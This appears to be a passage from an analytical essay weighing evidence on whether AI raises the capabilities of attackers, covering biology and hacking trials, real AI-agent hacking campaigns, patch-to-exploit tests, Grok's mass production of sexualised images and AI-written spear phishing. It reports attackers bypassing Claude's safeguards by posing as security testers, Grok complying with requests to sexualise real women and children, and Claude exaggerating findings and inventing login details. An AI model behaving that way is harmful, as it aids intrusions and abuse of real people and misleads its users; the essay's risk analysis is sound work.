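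AI made no clear difference on one of the eight sets, where the control group scored 58% and the AI group 53%. For this set, the researchers had given the human participants the published paper the task was based on, and they think this removed the need to search for it. This partly supports the "already available" argument, since AI added little once people had the right source. It also suggests that finding the source is a real part of the work, and that AI can do it for them. The result is shaky, though, because the researchers accidentally left out part of the instructions and the models sometimes refused to help.

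### Trials in the laboratory

Los Alamos National Laboratory noted that its earlier work on GPT-4 had focused on written tasks, which do not test whether somebody could do the work by hand. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) reports a pilot there with ten employees who had never worked in a biology laboratory. Some had an AI model, and the others had only the internet. The AI group seemed to do somewhat better, but ten people are too few to rule out chance.

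*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes a much larger trial, which the research group Active Site ran in the summer of 2025. Active Site gave 153 novices, mostly undergraduates, eight weeks in a real laboratory to attempt five tasks resembling parts of ordinary virus research. They got goals but no instructions, and had to choose their own materials from a stock list. The AI group could use the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI with their safety classifiers (filters that block dangerous requests) switched off. The control group could use the internet, but with AI tools blocked.

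The main measure, which the team chose in advance, was how many people completed all three core tasks. Five of the 76 people in the control group did (6.6%), as did four of the 77 with AI (5.2%). AI therefore made no detectable difference on this measure.

The other results were more favourable to AI. In one core task, 69% of the AI group succeeded, about six days sooner than the control group, of whom 55% succeeded. The AI group also had a higher completion rate on 21 of the 22 smaller steps into which the team divided the work. Combining all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI multiplies the chance of success at a typical task by about 1.4, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, which makes it weaker evidence than the main comparison.

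Between the second and eighth weeks of the trial, participants with AI came to think it was helping them less, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped. Both groups rated YouTube as more useful than any single AI model.

In the control group, about one novice in 15 completed the core tasks in eight weeks with only the internet for help, so only a few people could use the published material. This is not the share of novices who could make a dangerous virus, because the trial supplied the laboratory and materials, simplified some of the work and let people do the tasks separately.

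### Which step held them back?

Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* compares doing well on a written biology test to memorising a driver's manual, which does not make somebody a good driver. Epoch AI had similarly criticised the tests AI companies used for missing physical bottlenecks, and said that trials of hands-on work would probably be needed.

Zhang and colleagues and Hong and colleagues tested largely the same generation of models, so differences between models can't explain the gap between the written and laboratory results. The obvious explanation is that AI supplies written advice, whereas laboratory work also depends on tacit knowledge. On this view, the bottleneck is manual skill, and a model that answers questions doesn't remove it.

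That now looks like only part of the explanation. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) reexamined the AI group's notebooks and conversations from the Active Site trial in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* They looked at a core task in which participants chose materials and a method on a computer before doing the work by hand. The original analysis had counted 56 people as requesting the right materials, but only 12 of them (21%) finished the task, which made the handwork look like the main obstacle.

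But many of those 56 had requested several materials, only some of which were right, and then used the wrong ones. By the new count, 29 people had used both the right materials and a method that could have worked. With the same 12 successes, the success rate for the handwork is 41%. The models had often given bad advice at a step that required no manual skill.

A hypothetical example shows why this matters for later models. Suppose 80% of novices choose correctly and 8% of those then manage the handwork, so 6.4% succeed overall. An AI model that made everyone choose correctly would raise this only to 8%. Now suppose 40% choose correctly and 16% of those manage the handwork. The overall rate is again 6.4%, but the same model would raise it to 16%. The two cases would look the same in a trial that records only the final result.

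Rodriguez, Mak and Admans say models from 2026 no longer make several of the mistakes they found, and cope better with badly written questions. They therefore think a new trial could find more uplift. This seems likely, but 17 of the 29 people who had chosen correctly still failed. The 29 may also have been more careful than the others, in which case better advice would help the rest less than the 29's 41% success rate suggests.

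### Trials of hacking

Unlike laboratory work, hacking takes place on a computer, where an AI model can often carry out a step as well as explain it. Mistakes also tend to show up within seconds, whereas in a laboratory they may take days.

Even so, the first large trial found little evidence that AI helped. The UK's AI Security Institute commissioned RAND to test 157 people between September 2025 and January 2026, and Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues published the results in May 2026 as *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*. Half the participants had AI. Both groups attempted three simulated attacks, each with several stages. Nearly everyone failed the harder ones, with or without AI, and most differences between the groups were small enough to be due to chance.

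On the easiest attack, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points for novices and 5 points for people with a technical background. Novices gained most on the first questions of each attack. Aguirre and colleagues suggest that AI gave novices some basic skills, or the motivation to keep going, more than it helped them with every step. If so, AI could increase the number of people who start learning to hack, an effect that an eight-hour test of success would mostly miss.

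In *Beyond Automation*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found a much larger effect. They matched 40 people in pairs, mainly by experience in penetration testing, which means attacking a system with its owner's permission to find its weaknesses. One person in each pair, chosen at random, could use an AI agent. Everyone had eight hours to attack a practice network and earned points for each weakness they demonstrated.

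People with the agent averaged 66 points, and people without it averaged 27. The person with the agent scored higher in 18 of the 20 pairs. Thirteen of the 20 people with the agent found a weakness in the protected internal part of the network, compared with three of the 20 without it. Working alone, the same agent scored 76 points, more than the average person using it, but never got inside that part of the network.

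Several differences may explain why Yu and colleagues found a clear effect and Aguirre and colleagues did not. The agent Yu and colleagues tested was newer than the chatbots in the RAND trial and could act on its own, and their participants were not recruited as novices. The scoring may also have mattered. Awarding points for each weakness captures partial progress, but if almost nobody completes an attack, counting only completed attacks does not separate people who nearly finished from people who never started.

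Who gains most from AI is still unclear. In Aguirre and colleagues' figures, novices appear to gain most, although the difference could be chance. EURECOM (2025), a French research institute, found that AI let novices understand unfamiliar programs as well as experts did, but that it was least useful for finding security flaws, because false alarms misled people. By contrast, IT Brief New Zealand's *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (2026) reports that experienced teams in a hacking contest gained a lot from AI and weaker teams much less. The contest was not a trial, and the 120 teams with AI were not chosen at random from the 1,078 that took part, so they may have differed from the others to begin with.

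Most of these results would make sense if novices gain a lot from AI when its answers are right or easy to check, and experienced people gain more when the user has to notice that an answer is wrong.

### Two readings of a null result

The main results from Active Site and RAND were null, meaning they showed no clear difference between the groups. Somebody who uses the "already available" argument will read a null result as evidence that AI adds nothing to what the internet already offers. A critic will reply that the trial could not have detected what AI adds. To choose between these readings, one needs to know how large an effect the trial could have missed.

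Active Site's team had planned for 19% of the control group and 40% of the AI group to complete the core tasks. Outside forecasters had expected 12% and 27%. Hong and colleagues calculated that, because so few people finished, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Doubling the odds from the control group's 6.6% success rate would give a rate of about 12% in the AI group. Even if AI had raised the rate to about 17%, the trial would have missed the increase roughly a quarter of the time.

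The 95% range for the main result runs from AI cutting the success rate by about three-quarters to multiplying it by 2.6. This range is consistent with AI helping, but it counts against the very large effects some people had feared, such as a fivefold increase, at least for these novices and these models. METR (2026), in a post by one of the trial's authors, reports that the result surprised most experts and forecasters, and that several people lowered their risk estimates somewhat.

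RAND's hacking trial had a similar problem with its harder attacks. When nearly everyone fails, a trial can show that AI did not help people enough to succeed, but not how close it brought them to succeeding.

For an attack that could kill many people, most of the risk comes from the few who succeed, and averages can also hide a change in their number. Suppose that 1% of novices would succeed with the internet alone and that AI raises this to 2%. Among 10,000 people willing to try, the number who succeed would double from 100 to 200. But a trial with 75 people in each group would expect about one success without AI and one or two with it, a difference too small to distinguish from luck. The best performers may not be the ones using AI. In Yu and colleagues' trial, the highest score, 158 points, came from someone without AI, while the best score with AI was 135.

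The trials also differ from real attacks in ways that could make their results too low or too high. Eight weeks is long for a trial, but a determined attacker could work for longer and spend more time learning to use AI well. In the Active Site trial, 40% of the AI group never uploaded a picture to ask what was going wrong. But the trials also left out some difficulties a real attacker would face, such as finding equipment and materials and avoiding attention. METR acknowledges that nobody yet knows whether such trials overestimate or underestimate the effect of AI in the real world.

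Trial results with safeguards switched off, as in Anthropic's and Active Site's trials, are a better guide to an open-weight model whose users can remove its refusals, while results with safeguards on are a better guide to a company's own service. Half of the people with AI in RAND's hacking trial met refusals, and 40% of those people had to ask at least three more times. Zhang and colleagues, by contrast, reported that about 90% of their AI users gave no sign of difficulty with safeguards. That figure may make the safeguards look weaker than they were, since people do not always mention difficulties.

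### Results that go out of date

The Active Site trial took a team of four more than a year and cost $1.9 million, according to METR. Companies released four new leading models while it was running, and the results came out six months after the last session. RAND's hacking results became outdated even faster. *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) reported in June that newer AI agents had solved the same challenges in under an hour each with little human guidance. A null result from 2025 is therefore weak evidence about a model released in late 2026, especially in hacking.

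The control group is becoming dated too. Active Site had to block the AI summaries that search engines now show by default, so its comparison was with an internet that most people no longer use. A comparison with people who have no AI also can't show how much a new model adds to the ones people already have. Anthropic measured that in 2026 by testing Mythos Preview on a written virology task. People using it averaged 4.3 critical mistakes, compared with 6.6 for people using an older model, Claude Opus 4.6.

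METR proposes running large trials about twice a year and using cheaper written tests for the models released in between. If a trial found a large effect, companies could tighten the safeguards on models already in use. METR accepts that this works only for releases that can be reversed, which rules out open-weight models.

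## AI agents exploiting published flaws: field campaigns and tests

By late 2026, investigators had detailed records of attackers using AI agents against real organisations. These records add to the evidence from trials, in which volunteers with nothing to gain attack a practice network for a few hours. Most of the recorded attackers used flaws that vendors had already disclosed and tools that anyone could download, so the records help show what automation adds to a known attack.

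### Print servers at 395 organisations

PaperCut is a program that schools, companies and other organisations use to manage printing. On 27 August 2026 its maker issued emergency patches for flaws that attackers were already exploiting, SC Media reported. Riley (2026) reports in *Google says an AI framework turned security patches into exploits* that security researchers using AI produced their own working exploits in only a day.

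On 31 August an attacker who probably speaks Russian started work on the same flaws. GreyNoise, which sells data about internet attacks, had tracked one of the attacker's addresses since July and pieced together a timeline. The attacker began with an empty workspace and broke into the first real server, in Australia, just under four hours later. The next morning hundreds of AI agents started on a list of targets. They got into 11 organisations in 26 seconds and 78 within an hour. By the following afternoon they had broken into at least 440 servers in 48 countries, and GreyNoise could name 395 of the organisations affected.

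The agents had much less success once they were inside. They collected login details from 280 of the servers but gained full control of the network at only 12 organisations. Speed was not the obstacle, since gaining control at those 12 took between 5 and 144 minutes.

GreyNoise gives two other reasons. Some victims had better defences, and in at least one case a commercial firewall kept the agents out. The attacker also did not follow up many break-ins for days. GreyNoise does not say how many networks each reason explains. If the attacker simply had not got round to most of the victims, the figure of 12 understates what the agents could do.

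The security company Blackpoint Cyber also found this campaign, starting from an attack on a PaperCut server. Its *Death by a Thousand PaperCuts* describes how staff stopped the attack, traced it back, and found the attacker's working files open to anyone on the web. The files included notes an AI assistant had kept for itself on what it had finished, what had gone wrong and what to try next.

One of these notes sorted 291 failed targets by cause. In 217 cases the break-in itself had stalled. In 60 the attacker's code had run but could not create an administrator account, in seven of them because the server was not running Windows. The other 14 were timeouts and unusual cases. The attacker's software could work on 200 targets at once and retry failed targets up to 100 times. Few criminals would have the patience to do this by hand, and most would presumably have moved on to easier victims.

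Blackpoint Cyber concluded that AI's main contribution was reducing the human effort needed to run the campaign, "not a novel exploit technique". Almost every component was already available. The flaws were public, the AI model came from the Chinese company DeepSeek, and the attacker's collection of free tools included Mimikatz and Empire, which both featured in the 2019 dispute over offensive security tools. GreyNoise did not see the attacker use everything in the collection. Anyone who had released one of these components could truthfully have said that it was nothing new.

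The campaign is good evidence that AI can raise one of the four factors, the number of attempts per attacker. It is weaker evidence that AI can raise the number of attackers, because this attacker had been attacking other companies' products for weeks beforehand and was evidently not a beginner.

It is also weak evidence of harm. GreyNoise could not tell whether the attacker meant to steal data, demand ransoms or sell the access. Nearly half of the 440 servers (204) belonged to schools and other educational bodies, probably because many PaperCut customers are in education. Like Herley's gang with too few money mules, an attacker with 440 print servers may be unable to use them all. If the attacker can negotiate with only a few victims at a time, breaking into 440 servers may not bring in much more money than breaking into 40.

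The attacker did not fully control the agents either. The attacker gave them a list of 28 countries to avoid, starting with Russia and China, but 20 of the 440 servers were in eight of those countries. Neither company knows why the attacker wanted to avoid them. Criminals often avoid targets in their own region so that the local police won't pursue them. If that was the reason, each mistake increased the attacker's risk of arrest.

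### The operator whose agent failed

Unit 42, the research arm of Palo Alto Networks, investigated a campaign that went very differently. Palo Alto Networks sells protection against such attacks and advertises it in the article reporting the campaign. The attacker was a single Chinese-speaking operator based in Zhuhai, who described themselves as a security researcher. In May 2026 the operator instructed an AI agent, also running on a DeepSeek model, to find and attack vulnerable systems. Unit 42 recovered no later instructions to the agent.

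The agent started with a published flaw in one program and found 84 installations of that program on the internet. Only one ran a vulnerable version, and the attack on it failed because the exploit needed settings that installation lacked. The agent decided the program was not worth more effort and looked for a more promising target.

The agent chose n8n, a popular automation program, partly because a published exploit for it had 258 stars on GitHub, the site's equivalent of likes. China alone had 25,209 installations. The agent sampled about 100 of them, checked roughly 40, and found three running vulnerable versions. All three attacks failed, again because of the settings. A scan of more than 50 others found nothing the agent could use.

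The operator had more success exploiting other flaws by hand. Unit 42 confirmed that the operator stole data from three organisations and ran commands on 11 systems. The operator also tried to break into 12 other systems, without a confirmed result.

The bottleneck in this campaign was finding a target on which the exploit would work. The agent could download exploit code, list possible targets and check their versions in a few minutes. Unit 42 equates this to "hundreds of hours" of manual work, which seems high for a check of about 40 addresses. But GitHub stars, which show only that people liked the code, don't show how many servers have the settings it needs. The PaperCut attacker avoided this problem by choosing a flaw that others were already exploiting successfully and by starting only four days after the patch.

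Unit 42 argues that the agent failed by a narrow margin, since targets with weaker settings would have let it in. Whether the margin was narrow depends on how common such targets are, and the agent's sample was too small to show that. If one in 1,000 of the Chinese n8n installations had the necessary settings, there would be about 25 potential victims, but a random sample of 100 would have about a 90% chance (0.999¹⁰⁰) of containing none of them. Unit 42 thinks the agent kept its sample small to save on computing costs. If so, the same agent with a bigger budget might have found some victims, though it would have spent most of the money on servers it could not enter.

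The agent and the operator attacked different flaws in different places, and the record of the agent's work covers a single session, so the operator's greater success doesn't show that a human attacks better than an agent. The manual work may also not have been entirely manual. Unit 42 found signs that the operator had used OpenAI's coding tool Codex in the folders where they developed exploits, but the logs were gone. OpenAI told Unit 42 that its safeguards had blocked requests that broke its rules and that it had shut down an account it linked to the campaign, but the operator could still use DeepSeek.

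Unit 42 learned all this because the agent, when asked to share some files, mistakenly put the operator's whole home folder on the open internet. The folder included target lists, passwords for AI services and a record of the agent's attacks. The PaperCut attacker had also left files exposed. Investigators therefore know most about careless attackers, who may be less successful than careful ones or may be more common.

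### Spies with ordinary tools

The first widely discussed case of this kind involved a much better-resourced attacker. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes how a group that Anthropic believes was sponsored by the Chinese state used Claude against about 30 targets, including technology companies, banks and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions. The attackers bypassed Claude's training by claiming to work for security firms testing their clients' defences.

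Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80% to 90% of the hands-on work. In one example, Claude worked for one to four hours, then a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing the results and approving the next stage. If every four hours of AI work needs ten minutes of human attention, one person can in principle run 24 such operations at once.

The group relied overwhelmingly on free programs that security testers use, and the software it wrote itself mostly connected those programs to Claude. In the comments under Schneier's *AI as Cyberattacker* (2025), readers discussed a complaint that Anthropic had not published the technical traces defenders would need to check their own networks for the attack. One reader wondered whether those traces mattered much when the tools were so ordinary, and whether the speed and scale were the real news. The same reader cited Marcus Hutchins, a security researcher,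 as saying that most organisations just need to improve their basic defences.

The complaint about evidence is reasonable, because Anthropic was the only source for most of its claims. Anthropic also sells Claude, and its report recommends using AI for defence. But a company has no obvious reason to invent a story in which spies fool its own product. Hutchins's advice may well be right even if the campaign was new in an important way. Good basic defences stop an attack whether a person or an AI carries it out. Organisations without them may have been relying on skilled attackers having no time to target them, and automation weakens that protection even if every tool is old.

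Anthropic also said that less experienced groups could now potentially carry out attacks on this scale. The case it reported is poor evidence for that, because Anthropic describes the attackers as well resourced and professionally coordinated. A state intelligence service could presumably have attacked 30 targets without AI by using more staff.

Claude also frequently exaggerated its findings and sometimes made things up, such as login details that did not work. The group had to check every result, which used up some of the time it had saved. This is an annoyance for a state with trained staff, but a beginner might not know which results to check, a problem that also came up in the trials with novices.

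### From a patch to an attack without a person

In November 2026 Google reported an attacker who had removed people from more of the process. Google Threat Intelligence Group wrote in the subtitle of its *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) that AI agents' activity had crossed "a significant threshold". Riley notes that two months earlier the group had said it had not seen any fully autonomous attack system used on real targets.

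Another exposed server held exploit_agent, a program connected to several AI models. The program monitored patches to popular web software, identified what each patch had fixed, wrote an exploit and ran it. Comments in the files were in Russian, and the operator seemed most interested in French media, entertainment and education websites.

In the espionage campaign, people picked the targets and approved the main steps. The agent in Zhuhai chose its own targets but did not break into any. With exploit_agent, the operator apparently only had to start the program. Kelli Vanderlee, a senior analyst at Google, told Information Age that exploit_agent was the first example the group had found of an attacker automating everything from discovering a flaw to gaining access (*Google uncovers AI hacks with no human input*, 2026). Craig Costello, a computer scientist at the Queensland University of Technology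 who was not involved, described it more cautiously as a system set up to go from a published fix to "an attempted break-in".

It is hard to tell how well exploit_agent worked. The server held data stolen from victims, but it also held conventional attack scripts, and it is unclear from the press accounts whether the data was stolen with exploit_agent or with the scripts. Markovic quotes a comment describing the program as a "pilot". One script was for removing rival attackers' back doors, which suggests that several groups were competing for the same websites. If so, some of exploit_agent's victims would have been hacked anyway.

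Google, which sells threat intelligence, wrote that "the mechanics of the intrusions remain the same" and that the difference lay in speed and scale. It also thought that attackers might gain more from using AI on patched flaws than from using it to search for unknown ones, because a patch gives the AI a limited amount of material to examine. Costello expected governments to keep an advantage in long, sophisticated operations, while AI would let small criminal groups do work that previously required a specialist.

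Google saw several other groups using free AI attack programs for parts of an intrusion. These programs are noisy, as Hultquist said of autonomous attacks, and the noise helps defenders. But defenders also have to sort through a large number of AI-written exploits that do not work. These exploits waste unskilled attackers' time too, since they cannot easily tell whether an exploit works until they try it.

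### What it costs to exploit a patch

Attackers do not publish their failures or costs, so tests are a better guide than real attacks to how often AI can turn a patch into an exploit and how much it costs. In *Measuring LLMs’ impact on N-day exploits*, Xiao, Abbott and colleagues (June 2026) tested several Anthropic models on patches for the Firefox browser and the core of Windows. The authors work for Anthropic, which sells the models they tested.

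The models got each patch, but no existing exploit and no internet access. For the Windows flaws they also got Microsoft's short public notice, while for Firefox they got only the name of the affected component and a severity rating. They had three attempts at each flaw, with their safeguards off. A model first had to make the unpatched program crash on demand, to prove it had found the flaw, and then turn the crash into a working exploit.

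| Test | Mythos Preview | Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Firefox: crash | 14 of 18 | 11 of 18 |
| Firefox: working exploit | 8 of 18 | 2 of 18 |
| Windows: crash | 18 of 21 | 15 of 21 |
| Windows: full control of the machine | 8 of 21 | 0 of 21 |

Mythos Preview was only slightly better than Opus 4.8 at causing crashes but far better at producing exploits. Opus 4.8 was on general sale at the time, while Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview to selected organisations. A test that measured only crashes would have made the restricted model look only slightly more dangerous than the public one.

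Mythos Preview produced its first Firefox exploit in just under an hour and all eight in about 12 hours. Mozilla adds fixes to Firefox's public source code before it sends them to users, and for these flaws the median wait was 19 days. During that time, attackers could study a fix that ordinary users could not yet install. Telling people to update promptly does not shorten this part of the delay.

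The eight Windows exploits cost $15,700 in total, or about $2,000 each, which is not much less than the $3,000 median price Allodi found for a single exploit on the Russian market. The comparison is loose because the flaws and the years differ, but it suggests that at this price AI would have attracted buyers mainly because it was fast and could produce exploits that nobody was selling.

Both tests left out parts of a real attack. The Firefox exploits worked on the component that runs websites' code, tested separately from the rest of the browser. The Windows exploits turned an ordinary user's access into full control, so an attacker would first have needed that access. Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker must also find targets, deliver the exploit and avoid detection, but they argue that writing the exploit had been the step most limited by scarce expertise.

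They also write that a lone operator can now do this work "with no specialized expertise", but their experiment did not test that claim. Experienced researchers had built the test system, prepared the material for the models and set up automatic checks on the results. A beginner would have had to do all of that or find somebody else's version. The free attack programs that criminals were using by the autumn may have supplied some of what a beginner would need.

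An attacker who can check attempts automatically can tolerate many failures if each attempt is cheap. In November, Anyday Security published *“No Public PoC” Is Dead* (2026), which describes giving GLM-5.3 the official notice and the patch for hundreds of flaws in Chrome, Firefox, Windows and Linux. The model produced at least a repeatable crash for more than 200 of them. The median cost was $25.42, and 80% of the working exploits were for flaws with no public exploit.

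This result is important if it holds up, because GLM-5.3 is an open-weight model and no company can cut off a criminal who runs it. But Anyday Security was promoting its own product and left out some figures that readers need. It does not say how many working exploits it produced, as opposed to crashes, or exactly how many flaws it tried. It is also unclear whether the median cost includes failed attempts. If it does not, and one attempt in five succeeds, an exploit costs an attacker about $125.

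Most flaws have no public exploit, which makes the 80% figure less surprising. Suppose the company tested 300 flaws, 270 of them without public exploits, and the model produced 40 exploits for those 270 and ten for the other 30. Then 80% of its exploits would be new, even though it succeeded on only 15% of the flaws without public exploits, compared with 33% of the others. The company says defenders commonly treat a flaw as less urgent until someone publishes an exploit for it, and the result still undermines that habit.

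The company's product raises its own disclosure problem. Anyone can look up on its website, for free, whether AI can exploit a given flaw, but the company gives the exploit only to defenders whose identity it has checked. The free answer also helps attackers because, as with the horsepox experiment, knowing that something can be done is worth money even without the method. If the model can exploit one flaw in five, an attacker who looks up the answers first avoids paying for the four attempts in five that would fail.

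### How many of the attacks would have happened anyway?

The *International AI Safety Report*, which more than 100 experts helped to write, reviewed the evidence on cyberattacks in February 2026, before any of that year's campaigns described here. It found that AI was automating more parts of an attack, but that fully autonomous attacks "remain limited", in a passage TechInformed quoted. AI systems could not reliably carry out long, multi-stage attacks. They ran irrelevant commands, lost track of what they had done and failed to recover from simple errors.

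Later events made much of this outdated. The PaperCut agents kept track of hundreds of targets and learned from their errors, and exploit_agent went from patch to attack without human help. The finding about reliability has held up better, since the agent in Zhuhai failed against every target and the PaperCut agents took full control of very few networks.

Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), who wrote the report, also warned that evidence from incidents rarely shows whether AI caused a trend, because something unrelated may have caused it. The exposed servers solve part of this problem because they contain direct evidence that AI did the work in particular campaigns. They cannot show what the same attackers would have done without AI.

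The number of PaperCut break-ins due to AI can be roughly estimated. Suppose that without AI the attacker would have needed ten more days to prepare, and that owners patched 10% of the remaining vulnerable servers each day. After ten days, 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%, of the servers would still have been vulnerable, so the attacker would have broken into about 150 instead of 440. AI would then account for roughly 290 of the break-ins. If owners patched 2% a day, about 82% would still have been vulnerable, and AI would account for about 80.

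The two patching rates and the delay are invented. The estimate also assumes that the attacker would have had the patience to work through hundreds of servers by hand, which makes AI's contribution look too small, and that no other group would have reached them first, which makes it look too large. Daily counts of unpatched PaperCut servers after 27 August would at least replace the guess about patching with a measurement.

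## Fake sexual images and tailored scam messages

Campaigns by AI agents are so recent that nobody can say how many of the break-ins would have happened without the agents. Fake sexual images and scam messages tailored to one victim have longer records. People knew how to make both long before AI could, but AI removed most of the work.

### What photo editors could already do

For decades, a patient amateur with software such as Photoshop has been able to paste somebody's face onto a naked body. The "already available" argument is therefore unusually strong when used to defend an app that does the same job. The skill is common, the photos are often on the victims' own social media pages, and someone who can't edit them can ask or pay a person who can. A convincing fake also hurts the victim just as much however long it took to make. On this view, the law should punish people who make and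 share fakes, but not restrict the software.

Having to spend an evening making a fake sexual image would put off most people acting on a passing impulse, though it would hardly stop an obsessed stalker. The assumption that everyone who wanted a fake could already get one is therefore weak. Kapoor and colleagues found little added risk from open models in hacking, but thought the added risk was considerable for this kind of image.

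*@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit* (Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou, 2026) divides the older process into four steps: getting a tool, getting a photo of the victim, making the fake in private and posting it somewhere. Dedicated "nudifying" websites and apps took over the third step, and earlier studies cited in the paper examined 20 such websites and 29 apps. Users still had to find a website or app and then find somewhere to post the result.

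Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, combined all four steps. It has a public account on the social network X, which xAI owns. A user could ask it to alter a photo already on X, and Grok would post the result in the same conversation.

### Grok in January 2026

*How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (2026), a study of the technology behind such images, cites a May 2025 report by the news site 404 Media that Grok would already undress women in photos, in public on X. The surge in these images came seven months later. xAI introduced new image-editing features in December, and on the 31st Musk posted a Grok picture of himself in a bikini.

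*Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026) reported that Grok posted more than 4.4 million images in the next nine days, up fourteenfold from 311,762 in the nine days before. Better image editing and Musk's publicity arrived within weeks of each other, so we can't tell from the count how much of the increase was due to either.

Conger and colleagues estimated that at least 41% of the 4.4 million images, or 1.8 million, were sexualised images of women. They ran 525,000 of the images through two AI models, one to find images of women and one to detect whether they were sexual, and checked a selection by hand.

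The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), which researches online abuse, made a broader estimate that included men and children. It took a random sample of 20,000 images from an 11-day period and classed 12,995 as sexualised, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*. The same share of all 4.6 million images from that period is about three million. The sample also contained 101 sexualised images of children, which scales up to more than 23,000. Because that count is small, sampling error alone means the true number could be anywhere from about 19,000 to 28,000.

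The two estimates used different methods and agree on the rough scale, so the scale is probably right. But they count sexualised images whether or not the person shown consented. The CCDH counted any picture of a person in underwear or swimwear, and some users may have asked for pictures of themselves or of people who do not exist.

Even so, the numbers are hard to square with the Photoshop argument. If a skilled editor needed an hour for each fake, to use an invented figure, 1.8 million of them would take 900 people a year of full-time work. At six minutes each, they would still take 90 people a year. For comparison, Mr. Deepfakes, one of the largest forums for sexual fakes, hosted 43,000 videos of 3,800 people at its peak in 2023. (A video takes more work than a still image, so the comparison is a loose one.)

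Governments reacted quickly. The Daily Aus' *Grok created 3 million sexualised images in eleven days* reports that Indonesia and Malaysia were the first countries to act against Grok. Britain, India, Malaysia and the United States opened investigations, and the European Commission opened a formal investigation of X under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms.

On 8 January X limited Grok's image creation to paying users, and the number of images fell significantly. The following week X said that even paying users could no longer ask Grok's account for images of real people in revealing clothing. If most users could easily have made the fakes some other way, a small fee should not have reduced the total much. But the count covers only public posts, and some users may have continued in private on Grok's own app and website, where the restrictions did not apply.

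### Who makes the images, and of whom

The restrictions did not end the abuse on X either. Fontana and colleagues collected conversations with Grok from 19 February to 27 March and analysed about 50,000 in which it had produced an image. An AI model flagged 2,643 of these as containing sexual fakes of real people. A human reviewer confirmed 1,526, or about 3% of the conversations analysed.

That percentage is far below January's 41%, but the two are not comparable because Fontana and colleagues counted only conversations in which the user explicitly asked for such an image and Grok complied. Their reviewer also rejected 42% of what the AI model had flagged. The January estimates relied more heavily on AI models, so they should be treated with some caution.

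The confirmed cases came from 839 users. About 670 of them had one case each, while the nine most active accounted for a fifth of the cases. Few of the 670 would probably have learned to edit photos to make a single picture. The nine might well have learned, but they could not have made as many fakes by hand in the same time. Grok therefore seems to have increased both the number of people making fakes and the number each could make.

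Around 81% of the people in the images appeared to be women. Almost a quarter seemed to be private individuals, though the AI model that sorted them from celebrities and other public figures was right only about half the time.

There is less evidence about people who make sexual images of children. The Lucy Faithfull Foundation, a charity that helps offenders stop viewing such images, saw twice as many people using AI to view or make them as it had a year earlier, according to the Irish Examiner's *AI used to generate thousands more child abuse videos in 2025*. The figure covers only people the charity knows about, and it doesn't show whether they were new offenders or existing ones who had changed their methods.

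### More images, or more reports?

The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity that finds and works to remove child sexual abuse images online, has tracked AI-generated ones since 2023. The growth it reports varies widely depending on what it counts. The Star's *AI used to generate thousands more child abuse videos in 2025* (2026) gives 3,440 AI-generated videos for 2025, up from 13 the year before, an increase of more than 26,000%. Reports that contained realistic AI material rose from 193 to 491, according to IWF's *Reports of AI-generated child sexual abuse imagery soar by 154%* (2026). But IWF's *'Dangerous' AI child sexual abuse reaches record high as public backs clampdown* (2026) puts the total number of AI images and videos in 2025 at 8,029, an increase of only 14%.

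These figures also imply that analysts found about 7,000 still images in 2024, so the number fell by roughly a third in 2025. IWF's *AI-generated Child Sexual Abuse Imagery* gives 4,586 stills for 2025, about 1% of all the abuse images IWF recorded.

Pandey (2026), in *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%*, reports that the IWF found 6,310 AI images in the first half of 2026, 40% more than in the whole of 2025. If the second half matches the first, the 2026 total will be about 2.8 times the 2025 figure but only 1.8 times the 2024 one, because the count fell in 2025. That is still rapid growth, though less dramatic than the headline suggests.

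Greater willingness to report abuse probably doesn't explain the rise in AI reports, because the IWF's confirmed reports of all kinds rose by only 7% in 2025. However, its counts depend on where its analysts look and whether they can recognise an AI image. AI images are getting harder to recognise because many now look like ordinary, badly lit photographs, so the IWF may be missing more of them than it used to.

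Schoolchildren are among the victims. Report Remove, a British helpline, lets people under 18 ask to have sexual images of themselves removed. IWF's *Hundreds of British under-18s reporting nude or sexual imagery of themselves* (2026) counted 420 reports in the first half of 2026 in which the child believed at least some of the images were fake, compared with 397 in all of 2025.

A rise in fake images is harder to separate from a rise in reporting here. The helpline has let children mark an image as faked only since 2025, so there is no earlier figure, and some of the rise may come from more children using the option. The category also includes edits made without AI. Reports of sexual extortion of under-18s also passed their 2025 total by the middle of 2026, so children may have been using the helpline more overall. The published figures do not show whether classmates or strangers made the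 fakes.

### Scam emails written for one person

Phishing emails try to trick people into clicking a harmful link or giving away a password. Most are generic, because writing a different email for each victim (spear phishing) used to take too long.

Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*, tested whether AI could do the work. They recruited 101 people, mostly through universities, told them to expect targeted marketing emails, and randomly divided them into four groups:

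| Who wrote the email | Share who clicked the link |
|---|---|
| Existing spam, lightly adapted | 12% |
| Human experts | 54% |
| AI alone | 54% |
| AI, with a person checking and editing | 56% |

Researching and writing a personal email took the team 34 minutes by hand, while the AI did it for about four cents.

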